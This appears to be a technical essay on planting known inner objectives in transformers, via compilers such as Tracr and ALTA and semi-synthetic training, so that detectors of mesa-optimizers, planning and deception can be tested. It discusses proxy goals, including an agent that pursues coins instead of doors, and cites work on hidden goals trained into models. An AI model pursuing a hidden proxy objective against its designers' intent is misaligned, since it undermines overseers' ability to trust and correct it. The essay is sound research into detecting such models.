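# Planting known inner objectives in neural networks to test methods for detecting mesa-optimizers

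## What an inner optimizer is and why known examples are needed

A mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer, is a trained neural network that itself performs a search, meaning that it generates options, scores them by some criterion and outputs one that scores well. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs do well on a measure that the programmers chose. The programmers do not choose the procedure the trained network uses to produce its outputs, and for most networks nobody can fully describe that procedure. People who worry about inner optimizers therefore want a detector, a method for telling whether a network contains one. Testing a detector requires networks for which the answer is already known. One way to get such networks is to plant an optimizer in them, which means putting it there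 deliberately.

### The base objective and the inner objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization and related distinctions. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Under this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it succeeds in keeping water in a bottle, because the search was done by its designer.

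When training does yield an optimizer, there are two objectives to keep apart. The base objective is the loss or reward by which training selects among possible weights. The inner objective (mesa-objective in the original vocabulary) is the criterion by which the resulting network selects among its own outputs. Programmers specify the base objective. Nobody specifies the inner one, which is simply whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training. On the assumption that the inner optimizer finds the best policy under its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation as

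$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and E for an average over situations. The inner objective affects the training score only through the policy it leads to. Two inner objectives that lead to the same actions on the training data therefore get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that the two objectives "only have to agree on the training data".

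A proxy goal is a target that coincides with the intended one in training but can diverge from it later. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In those mazes, pursuing "reach a door" and pursuing "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects instead of the doors.

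They also give reasons to expect proxies. Many objectives fit the training data besides the one the programmers intended. A proxy can also be easier to pursue. Humans care directly about food and pain, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

Training need not produce an inner optimizer. Simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a network that learns the game does not need search. Hubinger and colleagues sketch a reason why search might help on varied tasks. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Finding a network that does x bits of search itself takes f(x) bits. The remaining bits are divided among the situations,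 so each situation gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits. As N grows, the first term shrinks but x stays the same. They present this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. In 2019, they expected inner optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then.

### A corridor with a door and a coin

A simple example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. An agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 1 or cell 5 ends the episode (one run of the task). A door always stands in cell 5, while a coin lies in cell 5 during training and in cell 1 at test. The intended goal is to reach the coin. The planted objective gives a reward of 1 for entering the door's cell and nothing for the coin.

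Three terms from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, make this precise. A reward is the number an objective assigns to a step, here 1 for entering the door's cell. A discount is a factor, 0.9 in the corridor, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A value function gives the expected future reward from each state under a given way of acting.

For an agent that walks straight to the door, cell 4 has value 1 because the next step collects the reward. Cell 3 has value 0.9, and cell 2 has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A planner in cell 3 steps right, because stepping right is worth 0.9, while stepping left and then turning back is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The same calculation for an agent that pursues the coin gives the other rows of the table.

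| Objective | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Best move from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, in training and at test | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | right |
| Coin, in training | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | right |
| Coin, at test | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | left |

In training, every value and every move is the same under both objectives. The test distinguishes the objectives because the door planner walks away from the coin.

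The test does not show whether the network contains a planner. A network that outputs "right" whatever the input makes the same moves as the door planner, in training and at test, without searching. An experimenter could catch this reflex by moving the door, but a network with the stored rule "step towards the door" would pass that check too. Because an optimizer is defined by its internal structure, matching behaviour is not enough to identify one. *three questions about mesa optimizers*, a forum post, suggests a behavioural shortcut of comparing a network's errors on easy inputs with its errors on inputs that seem to demand optimization. But the corridor has no hard inputs, and on richer tasks good heuristics may handle the hard ones.

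### What an investigator can look at

Looking inside a network means examining its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Much of the relevant work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which process a sequence of positions, such as words or the cells of the corridor. At each position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its results to. Attention moves information between positions, in proportions that the network computes from their contents. In a corridor transformer, if cell 5 has a door, attention could carry that information from the position for cell 5 to the position for the agent's cell.

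A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from the activations. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe trained to read the value of the agent's current cell could succeed on the reflex network, which computes no values. In the corridor, the cell's number determines its value, and the reflex network may well carry that number in its activations because it is part of the input. The probe's success therefore wouldn't show that a network plans.

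The investigator can go further with ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component and observing what the network can no longer do. Zeroing the component that encodes the door's position should leave the door planner with no preference between left and right, while the reflex network should keep stepping right. But ablation can also break a network for reasons unrelated to planning.

### The validation problem

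Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, built a detector of this kind for ordinary language models. Roughly, it counts a model as planning a later word if an internal feature points to that word in advance and passes a causal check. Suppressing the feature must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. They tested the detector on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which was given the opening line of a rhyming couplet and finished with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions, so the detector classified the line as improvised. Earlier work had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhyme in advance on a variant of the same prompt.

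The negative verdict on Gemma may well be right, but the detector would give the same result if the model held a plan outside the features it examines. It examines only features that one particular tool extracts, and only a subset of those, large enough to recover at least 60% of the model's prediction for the next word. Nainani and colleagues list their working assumptions, do not claim that their definitions are complete, and keep a "can't say" class for ambiguous cases, such as those where suppression turns the output into nonsense. They cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows the true answer for Gemma.

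Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe the same obstacle for deception detectors in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, which are needed to score a detector. They had hoped to create some by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but came to doubt that this would solve the problem. A model that learns to give wrong answers to users named Alice may just be producing a conditioned response, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. The same doubt applies to planning, because training a network to walk to the door guarantees, at best, that behavior, and the network may do it without planning.

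So ground truth, the known answer against which to score a detector, has to supply three things.

- **Presence:** whether the network contains an inner optimizer. This takes negative controls as well, networks like the corridor reflex that perform the task without one, since a detector that always answers "yes" would otherwise look perfect.
- **Location:** which components carry out the search and hold the objective. Without this nobody can grade a probe or an ablation that claims to have found them.
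- **Target:** what the inner objective is. In the corridor that means the door, a payment of 1 and a discount of 0.9.

A detector can get one of these right and another wrong, for example by reporting a planner that pursues the coin. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, states the research aim of reliably telling whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is, which covers presence and target. Location is the most contestable of the three. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that, at least in transformers and in the convolutional networks common in image processing, there is no reason to expect a separate optimizer module. If that is right, a benchmark that confines every planner to a separate module would reward detectors for finding a structure that other networks may not have.

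### Where known examples could come from

Web and preprint searches up to October 2026 found no published suite that combines a planted planner, a planted target and scores for detectors. The searches were limited, so one may exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists toy models with known mechanisms and synthetic tasks with ground-truth circuits as directions for future work. (A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given computation.) The review also leaves open whether explanations of mechanisms can have an objective ground truth.

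The nearest thing is *Pando*, a benchmark by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden decision trees, each of which gives a yes or no based on one to four of ten input fields. An automated investigator then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, tools that trace how sensitive the output is to each field improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. This is sobering, given that the rules were very simple and the ground truth was exact. Decision trees also don't plan or pursue goals, as an inner optimizer would.

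*IR$^3$* (2026) tries to recover something closer to an inner objective. It reconstructs the reward behind a language model's behaviour and compares the result with a known reward model, in five configurations. However, the known reward is the base objective that shaped the model, and the model's inner objective may differ from it.

Researchers disagree about where better ground truth should come from. Some favour writing the weights by hand, or computing them from a human-written program (a compiled transformer), because they then know the purpose of every component. Others favour networks with a built-in planning module, where the designers choose where the search happens and the network learns the reward in training. A third group trains transformers on regression problems with a known mathematical solution, then checks whether the network carries out that solution internally. Others train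 hidden goals into language models, which is more realistic but leaves the mechanism less certain. Still others prefer planners that emerged in training without being designed, such as a small network that learned to solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and establish the ground truth afterwards by reverse-engineering the network.

Three disputed questions underlie these preferences. One is whether a detector can distinguish planning from strong play that involves no planning. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) warned in *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* that sophisticated search may be hard to tell from crude but good enough heuristics, even in small maze-solving transformers.

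It is not always clear when a recovered objective counts as correct. An objective that assigns a reward of 2 to the door, or discounts by 0.8, leads to exactly the same moves in the corridor as the planted one, so a detector that reports it is not obviously wrong.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that planted optimizers resemble those that ordinary training might produce. It covers 61 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately gave an odd or problematic property in order to study it. Even among models that displayed the same planted behaviour equally often, how well interpretability tools could detect it depended heavily on the training method used to plant it.

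## Writing a planner directly into a transformer's weights

Researchers can be sure what a network computes by writing the computation themselves. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should first test interpretability tools on networks assembled from human-written programs. Most researchers currently test them on trained networks that nobody understands, which Lindner and colleagues compare to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. When the program is known, a tool is wrong if it reports a mechanism that contradicts the program.

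An alternative to writing a planner into the weights is to use a trained network that researchers have already analyzed by hand. Lindner and colleagues accept that such networks are more realistic, but the analysis is slow and the explanation it produces may be incomplete or wrong. They give the example of induction heads, a mechanism that researchers had proposed to explain how transformers learn from examples in their input. Later work showed that the explanation needed changes even for small networks. Grading a detector against the original explanation could have counted correct answers as errors.

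### From a program to weights

Their compiler, Tracr, takes programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Each RASP instruction corresponds roughly to something a transformer layer can do. Every variable is a sequence with one entry per input position. The programmer starts with two variables, the input tokens and their position numbers, and builds the rest using four operations.

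- An elementwise map applies the same function at every position, such as "is this token an x?".
- *Select* takes two sequences and a yes-or-no test, and produces a square grid of 0s and 1s. Each row marks the positions from which one position will read.
- *Aggregate* averages the entries of a sequence over the marked positions.
- *Selector width* counts the marked positions in each row. It is handy for sorting, because the number of smaller entries in a list gives an entry's place in the sorted order.

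Suppose a program should compute, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are x. A map turns the input x, a, c, x into 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, select picks out that position and all earlier ones, and aggregate averages their values, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr turns each map into an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. It turns a select and its aggregate into an attention head, one of several attention units that can run side by side in a layer. The compilation has six steps:

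1. Tracr traces the program into a graph that records which operation depends on which.
2. It lists the values each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are, though it may include values that never occur.
3. It translates each operation separately into a ready-made piece of network. For a variable with discrete values the MLP is a lookup table, and for a numerical one it is a piecewise linear approximation.
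4. It assigns the pieces to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate and every operation must come after its inputs, so some layers end up idle.
5. It gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, a set of coordinates that no other variable uses in any layer. A categorical variable, one with discrete values, gets one coordinate per value. A numerical variable gets a single coordinate that holds the number.
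6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The x-counting program compiles to a residual stream with 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, one holds the map's result, and one holds the final fraction, so a reader can follow the whole calculation by eye.

A RASP grid either marks a position or doesn't, but real attention gives every position at least a small share. Tracr therefore multiplies the attention scores by a large factor (100 by default) to make the shares of unmarked positions negligible. When a row marks no position, the head reads from a special token at the start of the sequence. Tracr also uses this token for counting. A head computes 1/(1 + w), where w is the number of marked positions, and the next MLP converts the result into w.

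### A planner for the corridor

The five-cell corridor with the door and the coin is small enough that a planner for it can be written in RASP. The network described below is only a design and has not been tested or published.

The planner uses value iteration, a standard method for computing a value function. It starts by giving every cell the value 0. In each sweep, it replaces a cell's value with the best that one step offers, which is the reward for entering a neighbouring cell plus 0.9 times that neighbour's current value:

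$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_{s'\in\{s-1,\,s+1\}}\big[\,r(s')+0.9\,V_k(s')\,\big]$$

Here s is cell 2, 3 or 4, V_k(s) is its value after k sweeps, and r(s′) is the reward for entering cell s′. The end cells keep the value 0 because the episode stops there. The sweeps go as follows when the reward is on the door in cell 5.

| | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
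| After sweep 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After sweep 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Further sweeps change nothing. An agent in cell 3 needs only two sweeps, because the second already compares 0.9 × 1 on the right with 0.9 × 0 on the left. An agent in cell 2 is three steps from the door, so it needs three sweeps.

The transformer represents each cell as one of five kinds of token: floor, an empty end, an end with only the door, an end with only the coin, or an end with both. The first MLP converts each token into a starting label: "goal" for an end that the objective rewards, "blank" for any other end, and 0 for floor.

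One block (an attention layer followed by an MLP) then performs one sweep. One head copies the left neighbour's label and another copies the right neighbour's. The MLP looks up the pair in a table, which gives the value of the better step. Stepping onto a goal is worth 1, onto a blank 0, and onto a cell with value v, 0.9v. At the end cells, both heads read the cell itself, and the table maps goal-goal to goal and blank-blank to blank, so the ends never change. No cell in between can produce those pairs, since none has an end on both sides.

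```
start = label(tokens)
L     = select(indices, indices, key is left neighbour of query)
R     = select(indices, indices, key is right neighbour of query)
v1    = better(aggregate(L, start), aggregate(R, start))
v2    = better(aggregate(L, v1),    aggregate(R, v1))
v3    = better(aggregate(L, v2),    aggregate(R, v2))
move  = side(aggregate(L, v2),      aggregate(R, v2))
```

*Label*, *better* and *side* are lookup tables, and *side* gives the direction of the better option. The network outputs a move for each cell, and the experimenter reads the move at the agent's position.

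The only values that occur are 0, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With the two labels for the ends, that makes six categories, so one coordinate per category stores them exactly. Tracr lets a head copy a categorical variable only if the head reads from a single position, as both heads here do.

This coding loses the magnitudes of the values, because the label "0.9" is only a name. The compiled tables record only which of two labels ranks higher and which label comes next. A program with a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.8 has the values 2, 1.6 and 1.28 in the same order, and would compile to the same weights, apart perhaps from the order of the coordinates. The program's author knows the planted discount is 0.9, but no detector could read that from this network. Numerical coding would put the actual magnitudes into the residual stream, but would introduce some approximation error in the MLPs.

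### Three networks that share one corridor

The planner above pursues whatever its first lookup table labels "goal". Changing that table gives a coin planner.

| Token | Label in the door planner | Label in the coin planner |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0 | 0 |
| Empty end | blank | blank |
| Door and coin | goal | goal |
| Door only | goal | blank |
| Coin only | blank | goal |

The two planners' weights differ only in two entries of one table. The training corridor contains only the first three kinds of token, for which the tables are identical, so the planners have the same activations in every layer and make the same moves during training. A detector that examines activations in the training corridor therefore cannot tell the planners apart. To do so, it has to run them in the test corridor or read the weights for tokens that never appear in training.

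The third network is a negative control. One head copies the position number of the cell with the door. An MLP then uses that number and the current cell's position number to look up the move, which is right if the door's number is higher and left if it is lower. The network doesn't compute values or compare options. In any corridor with one door, at either end, it makes the same move as the door planner from each of the three inner cells.

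An experimenter can use these networks to grade how well a detector identifies a planner's presence, location and target. If a probe appears to find values in the lookup-table network, for instance, the experimenter knows the result is a false positive.

The door planner has four blocks, counting the one that labels the tokens, while the lookup-table control fits into one. A detector could get a perfect score by counting layers, so the experimenter should pad the control with idle blocks or, better, with irrelevant computation. Lindner and colleagues warn of a similar shortcut. Tracr gives each variable its own coordinates, which makes the network easy to interpret from its activations alone. They suggest rotating the coordinates if an experiment needs to hide this structure.

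### Where the compiled planner falls short

Each sweep uses one block, so the four-block planner cannot find a goal more than three steps away. A corridor of fifty cells would need dozens of blocks. This limit doesn't seem specific to Tracr. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) reports that programs of depth k in C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting, define exactly the sets of strings that fixed-precision transformers of depth k can recognise. The result concerns recognising strings, not planning, but it ties the number of dependent steps to the number of layers in the same way.

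The network also grows wider with each sweep. Tracr reserves a variable's coordinates in all layers, even if only one later step uses that variable, and every sweep adds two copied labels and a new value. The lists of possible values get longer too. If the compiler tries every pair of inputs, a fourth sweep adds the label 0.729 for a cell with 0.81 on both sides, though no such cell exists. Longer lists make the tables larger, because every two-input table needs an entry for each possible pair. For C-RASP, *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* gives a width of about twice the number of variables and notes that overlapping codes might need less width.

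A finite set of values works for a corridor in which every step succeeds. If steps sometimes failed, a cell's value would be an average over outcomes. These averages would keep changing slightly with each sweep, so six labels would no longer be enough.

A planner written in RASP also cannot have a mild preference, such as stepping right 70% of the time because right looks somewhat better. RASP programs produce one discrete answer per position, while a language model gives a probability for every possible next token. Lindner and colleagues point out that components of trained models often just make some tokens a little more or less likely.

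Lindner and colleagues' broadest reservation is that compiled networks will always be simpler than trained ones, so they call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". It is less clear what a failure means. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, reason that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so a failure would be strong evidence against the method. Lindner and colleagues allow for exceptions, because some methods may rely on features that only trained networks have. For example, a tool for separating overlapping variables has nothing to separate when each variable has its own coordinates. It therefore seems wise to find out why a tool failed before discarding it.

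Lindner and colleagues also trained a projection that compresses a compiled network's residual stream into fewer coordinates. The x-counting network went from 14 coordinates to 6 without losing accuracy. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The compressed network seemed to have replaced a categorical variable with a numerical one. The program then no longer describes the network exactly, so the experimenter loses some of the ground truth. Semi-synthetic training is a later attempt to get realistic weights while keeping the algorithm.

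There is some evidence that RASP is a reasonable language for describing trained networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from transformers trained on individual algorithmic tasks, and finds that the transformers that generalise to longer inputs often implement simple RASP programs. It is not yet known whether this holds for language models.

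### Adding loops

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the fixed number of sweeps. Its compiler gives every layer the same weights, so a program can run the same block repeatedly. A halting rule ends the run when a chosen variable reaches a chosen value. ALTA programs also overwrite their variables, whereas Tracr creates a new one for each step.

One of their programs determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It passes a running answer one position to the right in each layer, so it needs N − 1 layers for a string of length N. Values would spread along the corridor in much the same way. An ALTA version of the planner could be one block that fetches both neighbours' labels, updates the cell and repeats until nothing changes. The same weights could then handle longer corridors, as long as the author had listed enough value labels in advance.

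ALTA also specifies the MLP's computation as a list of rules, each containing only the variables relevant to it, whereas Tracr's lookup tables need an entry for every combination of inputs. Shaw and colleagues used these rules to solve SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their program has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values, but the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The longest commands require up to 512 layers.

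A transformer that can express an algorithm won't necessarily learn it in training. Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. None learned to pass an answer along step by step. They behaved more like a program that counts all the 1s at once and then looks up whether the count is odd, which fails for counts larger than those in training. Similarly, a network trained on the corridor might learn a shallower algorithm even if it has enough layers for value iteration.

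ALTA has limited support for numbers and, like RASP, no probabilistic outputs. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general language, PSL, which can in principle express any computation. PSL programs compile to a modified transformer that consists only of attention.

### Tree search in twelve layers

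The corridor planner computes a value for every cell, which is impractical when there are millions of states. Larger problems need a search that chooses which state to visit next. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that transformers can implement such searches. In their setup, the tree of states is hidden at first. At each step, the searcher picks a state it has not visited, and the environment reveals that state's children and a noisy estimate of the average reward below it. Only a few leaves carry any reward.

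One of the search rules they cover is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest score, then repeats this from there until it arrives at an unvisited state. Children that the search has never visited go first. For the others the score is

$$\text{score}(s')=\frac{W(s')}{n(s')}+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(2\,n(s)\big)}{n(s')}}$$

where n counts visits, s is the parent, W(s′) is the sum of the estimates collected below the child s′, and c is a constant. The first term favours children that have done well so far, and the second favours children about which little is known. Suppose the search has visited a parent 10 times, one child 8 times with an average of 0.5 and the other child twice with an average of 0.4. With c = 0.1, the setting in Kim and colleagues' experiments, the scores are 0.56 and 0.52, so the search returns to the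 better-known child. With c = 0.5 they are 0.81 and 1.01, and it explores the other one.

Kim and colleagues show that a 12-layer transformer can implement this rule exactly if its residual stream has 26 + 7TB coordinates, where T is the number of search steps and B the largest number of children. For 50 steps in a tree with two branches per state, that is 726 coordinates. The depth stays the same for longer searches, but the width grows, because the network keeps several separate coordinates for each state.

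The input is a written record of the path taken, the estimate received and the children revealed at each step of the search so far. The first four layers work out which states belong to which step and add up the visits and estimates for each state. Layers 5 to 7 separate the states that the search selected from those that the environment only listed, and attach each listed state to its parent. Layers 8 and 9 retrieve the most recent state on the current path and its children. Layer 10 computes the children's scores. The last two layers start each path at the root and end it when it reaches an unvisited state.

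The UCT rule divides the sum W(s′) by the number of visits before adding the exploration term, but the printed formula for layer 10 omits the division. This looks repairable, because the layer has both numbers and the proof lets it compute any function of them. The proof can allow this because it replaces MLPs with arbitrary functions. It also replaces ordinary attention with an all-or-nothing version and omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step in standard transformers. Someone would still have to turn the weights for this idealised network into weights for an ordinary one.

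The construction is also incomplete as a source of planted optimizers, because its weights contain a search procedure but no objective. The environment supplies both the options and their estimated values. The corridor planner is far cruder, but its first lookup table does contain an objective. A planted tree searcher would similarly need a part of the network that evaluates states by a criterion the experimenter chose.

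Kim and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers to imitate the search rules. The trained networks matched the rules on measures such as how often they found the highest reward. But networks that imitated UCT, or another rule that follows paths from the root, gave noticeably different probabilities for the next state than the rule itself. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to training records that left out the paths, and partly to randomness in the rules. Anyone who judged the UCT imitators by their scores alone would have concluded that they ran UCT, which is a good reason to want some networks whose procedure is written directly into the weights.

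### Who writes the programs

A benchmark needs many such networks, and writing RASP is slow. Thurnherr and Scheurer tested whether language models could write it. They collected 121 small algorithms, used 20 as examples in the prompt and tested the models on the other 101. A program counted as correct only if it ran without errors, agreed with a Python version on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validator and compiled into a network that gave the right outputs on the same inputs.

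GPT-4-turbo solved 57 of the 101 tasks in RASP with five attempts at each, whereas it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. The RASP programs it got right were mostly easy, so it scored only 0.29 out of 1 when tasks were weighted by their number of RASP operations. Most programs in the collection use 3 to 10 operations, and the corridor planner needs about 15, so even this toy example would be among the harder ones. These results are for 2024 models, and Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the difficulty to shrink as models improved. A search in October 2026 found no newer score, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

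They wrote the missing programs by hand, and the resulting collection of 121 programs is still in use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists it and only one other suite, which has 86 programs.

Random generation produces far more programs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 RASP programs by combining operations at random, and trained a network to recover each program from its compiled weights. In 73% of test cases, the recovered program did the same thing as the original. Compiled weights, unlike trained ones, are mostly zeros, and Thurnherr and Riesen name this difference as an obstacle to using the method on real models. Such a collection is also unlikely to contain a planner. Maps with two inputs can make compilation very slow, so they discarded every program with more than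 two such maps, and the corridor planner has four.

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a newer tool that writes C-RASP programs automatically, without relying on language models or chance. It can also check whether two programs accept the same strings, and it takes at most 300 seconds per benchmark for both tasks. C-RASP programs output yes or no, so a planner would have to take that form, for example by accepting exactly the corridors in which the correct move is to step right. If C-RASP can express the door planner and its lookup-table control this way, the tool could test whether they agree on corridors of every length, which no finite set of trial runs can establish.

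## Making planted algorithms resemble trained ones

A compiled network has a known algorithm but unusual weights, most of them zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, regard this as a serious threat to evaluations, because a tool's score on such networks may not show how well it works on ordinary ones. They argue that an experimenter can have both a known algorithm and realistic weights by training a second transformer to follow the compiled program step by step. They call the resulting network semi-synthetic.

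The training has to constrain the second transformer's internal computation as well as its outputs, because a transformer trained only to copy the program's outputs could produce them with a different algorithm.

### Swapping a value from one run into another

The constraint comes from a test called an interchange intervention. An experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and stores one component's output. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input, the base, and replaces that component's output with the stored one. Making the same swap in the program predicts how the network's final output should change.

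In the corridor planner from the previous section, the door is in cell 5 of the base corridor and cell 1 of the source corridor. In the planner's last block, one attention head copies into each cell the value from the cell on its left, and another copies the value from the cell on its right. If the experimenter replaces only the left-copying head's output with its output on the source corridor, the planner predicts a step left from cell 2 and a step right from cell 4, as if the corridor had a door at each end.

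The lookup-table control cannot produce this pattern. It stores a single number for the door's position, so overwriting that number sends the agent left from every cell. The two networks make identical moves in ordinary runs but behave differently after the swap.

### Training on the swaps

Atticus Geiger and colleagues had earlier turned this test into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). The experimenter first assigns each variable V of the program H to one or more components Π(V) of the network N. Training then penalises any difference between program and network after the same swap:

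$$L_{\text{IIT}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(\text{Int}(H,b,s,V),\ \text{Int}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)$$

Here b is the base input, s is the source input, Int is the output after the swap, and Loss is a standard measure of error.

IIT never intervenes on components that the experimenter left unassigned. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one of its three components. The network can pass every swap on that component and give perfect answers while the other two components also affect the output. The answer key would then be incomplete, because it would list only one of the three components involved.

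Their strict version (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. It swaps the output of an unassigned component U and requires the answer to stay correct:

$$L_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{Int}(N,b,s,U)\big)$$

where y_b is the correct answer for the base input. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's ordinary output with y_b, without any swap. For the main networks, training continued until program and network agreed on every swap in a validation set and swaps of unassigned components never changed the answer. This usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor.

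In networks trained with plain IIT, some components outside the circuit still changed the output often. When the strict term was added, no such component did so in more than 9% of swaps, and most never did.

### The benchmark and its scores

The first evaluation of InterpBench used 17 networks. Sixteen followed Tracr programs, including the one from the previous section that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are x. The last followed a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, a task called indirect object identification.

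The collection later grew to 86 networks. GPT-4 helped write 26 of the 85 Tracr programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, more than most compiled networks have, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit.

Semi-synthetic networks have more natural-looking weights than compiled ones. For the x-counting task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each network's weight distribution was from that of a normally trained network, with 0 meaning identical. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the semi-synthetic one 0.16.

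They used the benchmark to compare five methods of circuit discovery, which try to find the components or connections responsible for a task.

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output, removing connections whose loss makes little difference.
- **Subnetwork probing** learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. An **edgewise** variant does this for connections.
- **Edge attribution patching** (EAP) estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A variant, **EAP with integrated gradients**, smooths these estimates.

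The score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A discovery method set to keep more connections finds more of the true circuit but also includes more false connections. The curve plots the share of true connections the method keeps against the share of false connections it keeps, across all settings. For a method that ranks the connections, the area under this curve equals the probability that a random true connection ranks above a random false one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

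Suppose that circuit discovery got an AUROC of 1 on a Tracr network and 0.73 on its semi-synthetic counterpart. In the second network, a false connection would outrank a true one roughly 27% of the time. A single pair like this would show that a perfect score on a compiled network need not carry over to another network with the same program. It would not show how large the drop usually is or what causes it, since the networks may differ in their number and size of heads as well as in their weights. When Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC's scores for connections across such pairs, it did at least as well on the Tracr network in all but five cases. They take this as a sign that circuits in semi-synthetic networks are harder to find.

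ACDC clearly beat ordinary subnetwork probing on the semi-synthetic networks, though an earlier comparison, mostly on circuits found by hand, had found no clear difference between them. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients. Plain EAP did badly, perhaps partly because of the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained until they scored perfectly. Methods that rely on gradients might do better on networks that were not trained so far.

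### How firm the ground truth is

A compiled network follows its program by construction, but a semi-synthetic one follows it only to the extent that training succeeded. The evidence for success comes mainly from the kind of swap used in training, and other interventions support it less clearly. Gupta and colleagues tested a network that computes the fraction of opening tokens so far minus the fraction of closing ones. When they set individual components outside its circuit to zero, the median component changed the output in 75% of tests. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zeroing may be an unreliable test, as many researchers already believe.

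They also replaced all the components outside a circuit at once with their average activations. In the x-counting network, the answers almost never stayed within 0.05 of the original, although 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. Replacing so many components can push a network into states that it never normally enters, so this doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. But a detector that relies on zeroing or averaging may flag a component that the key excludes, and that wouldn't clearly be a mistake.

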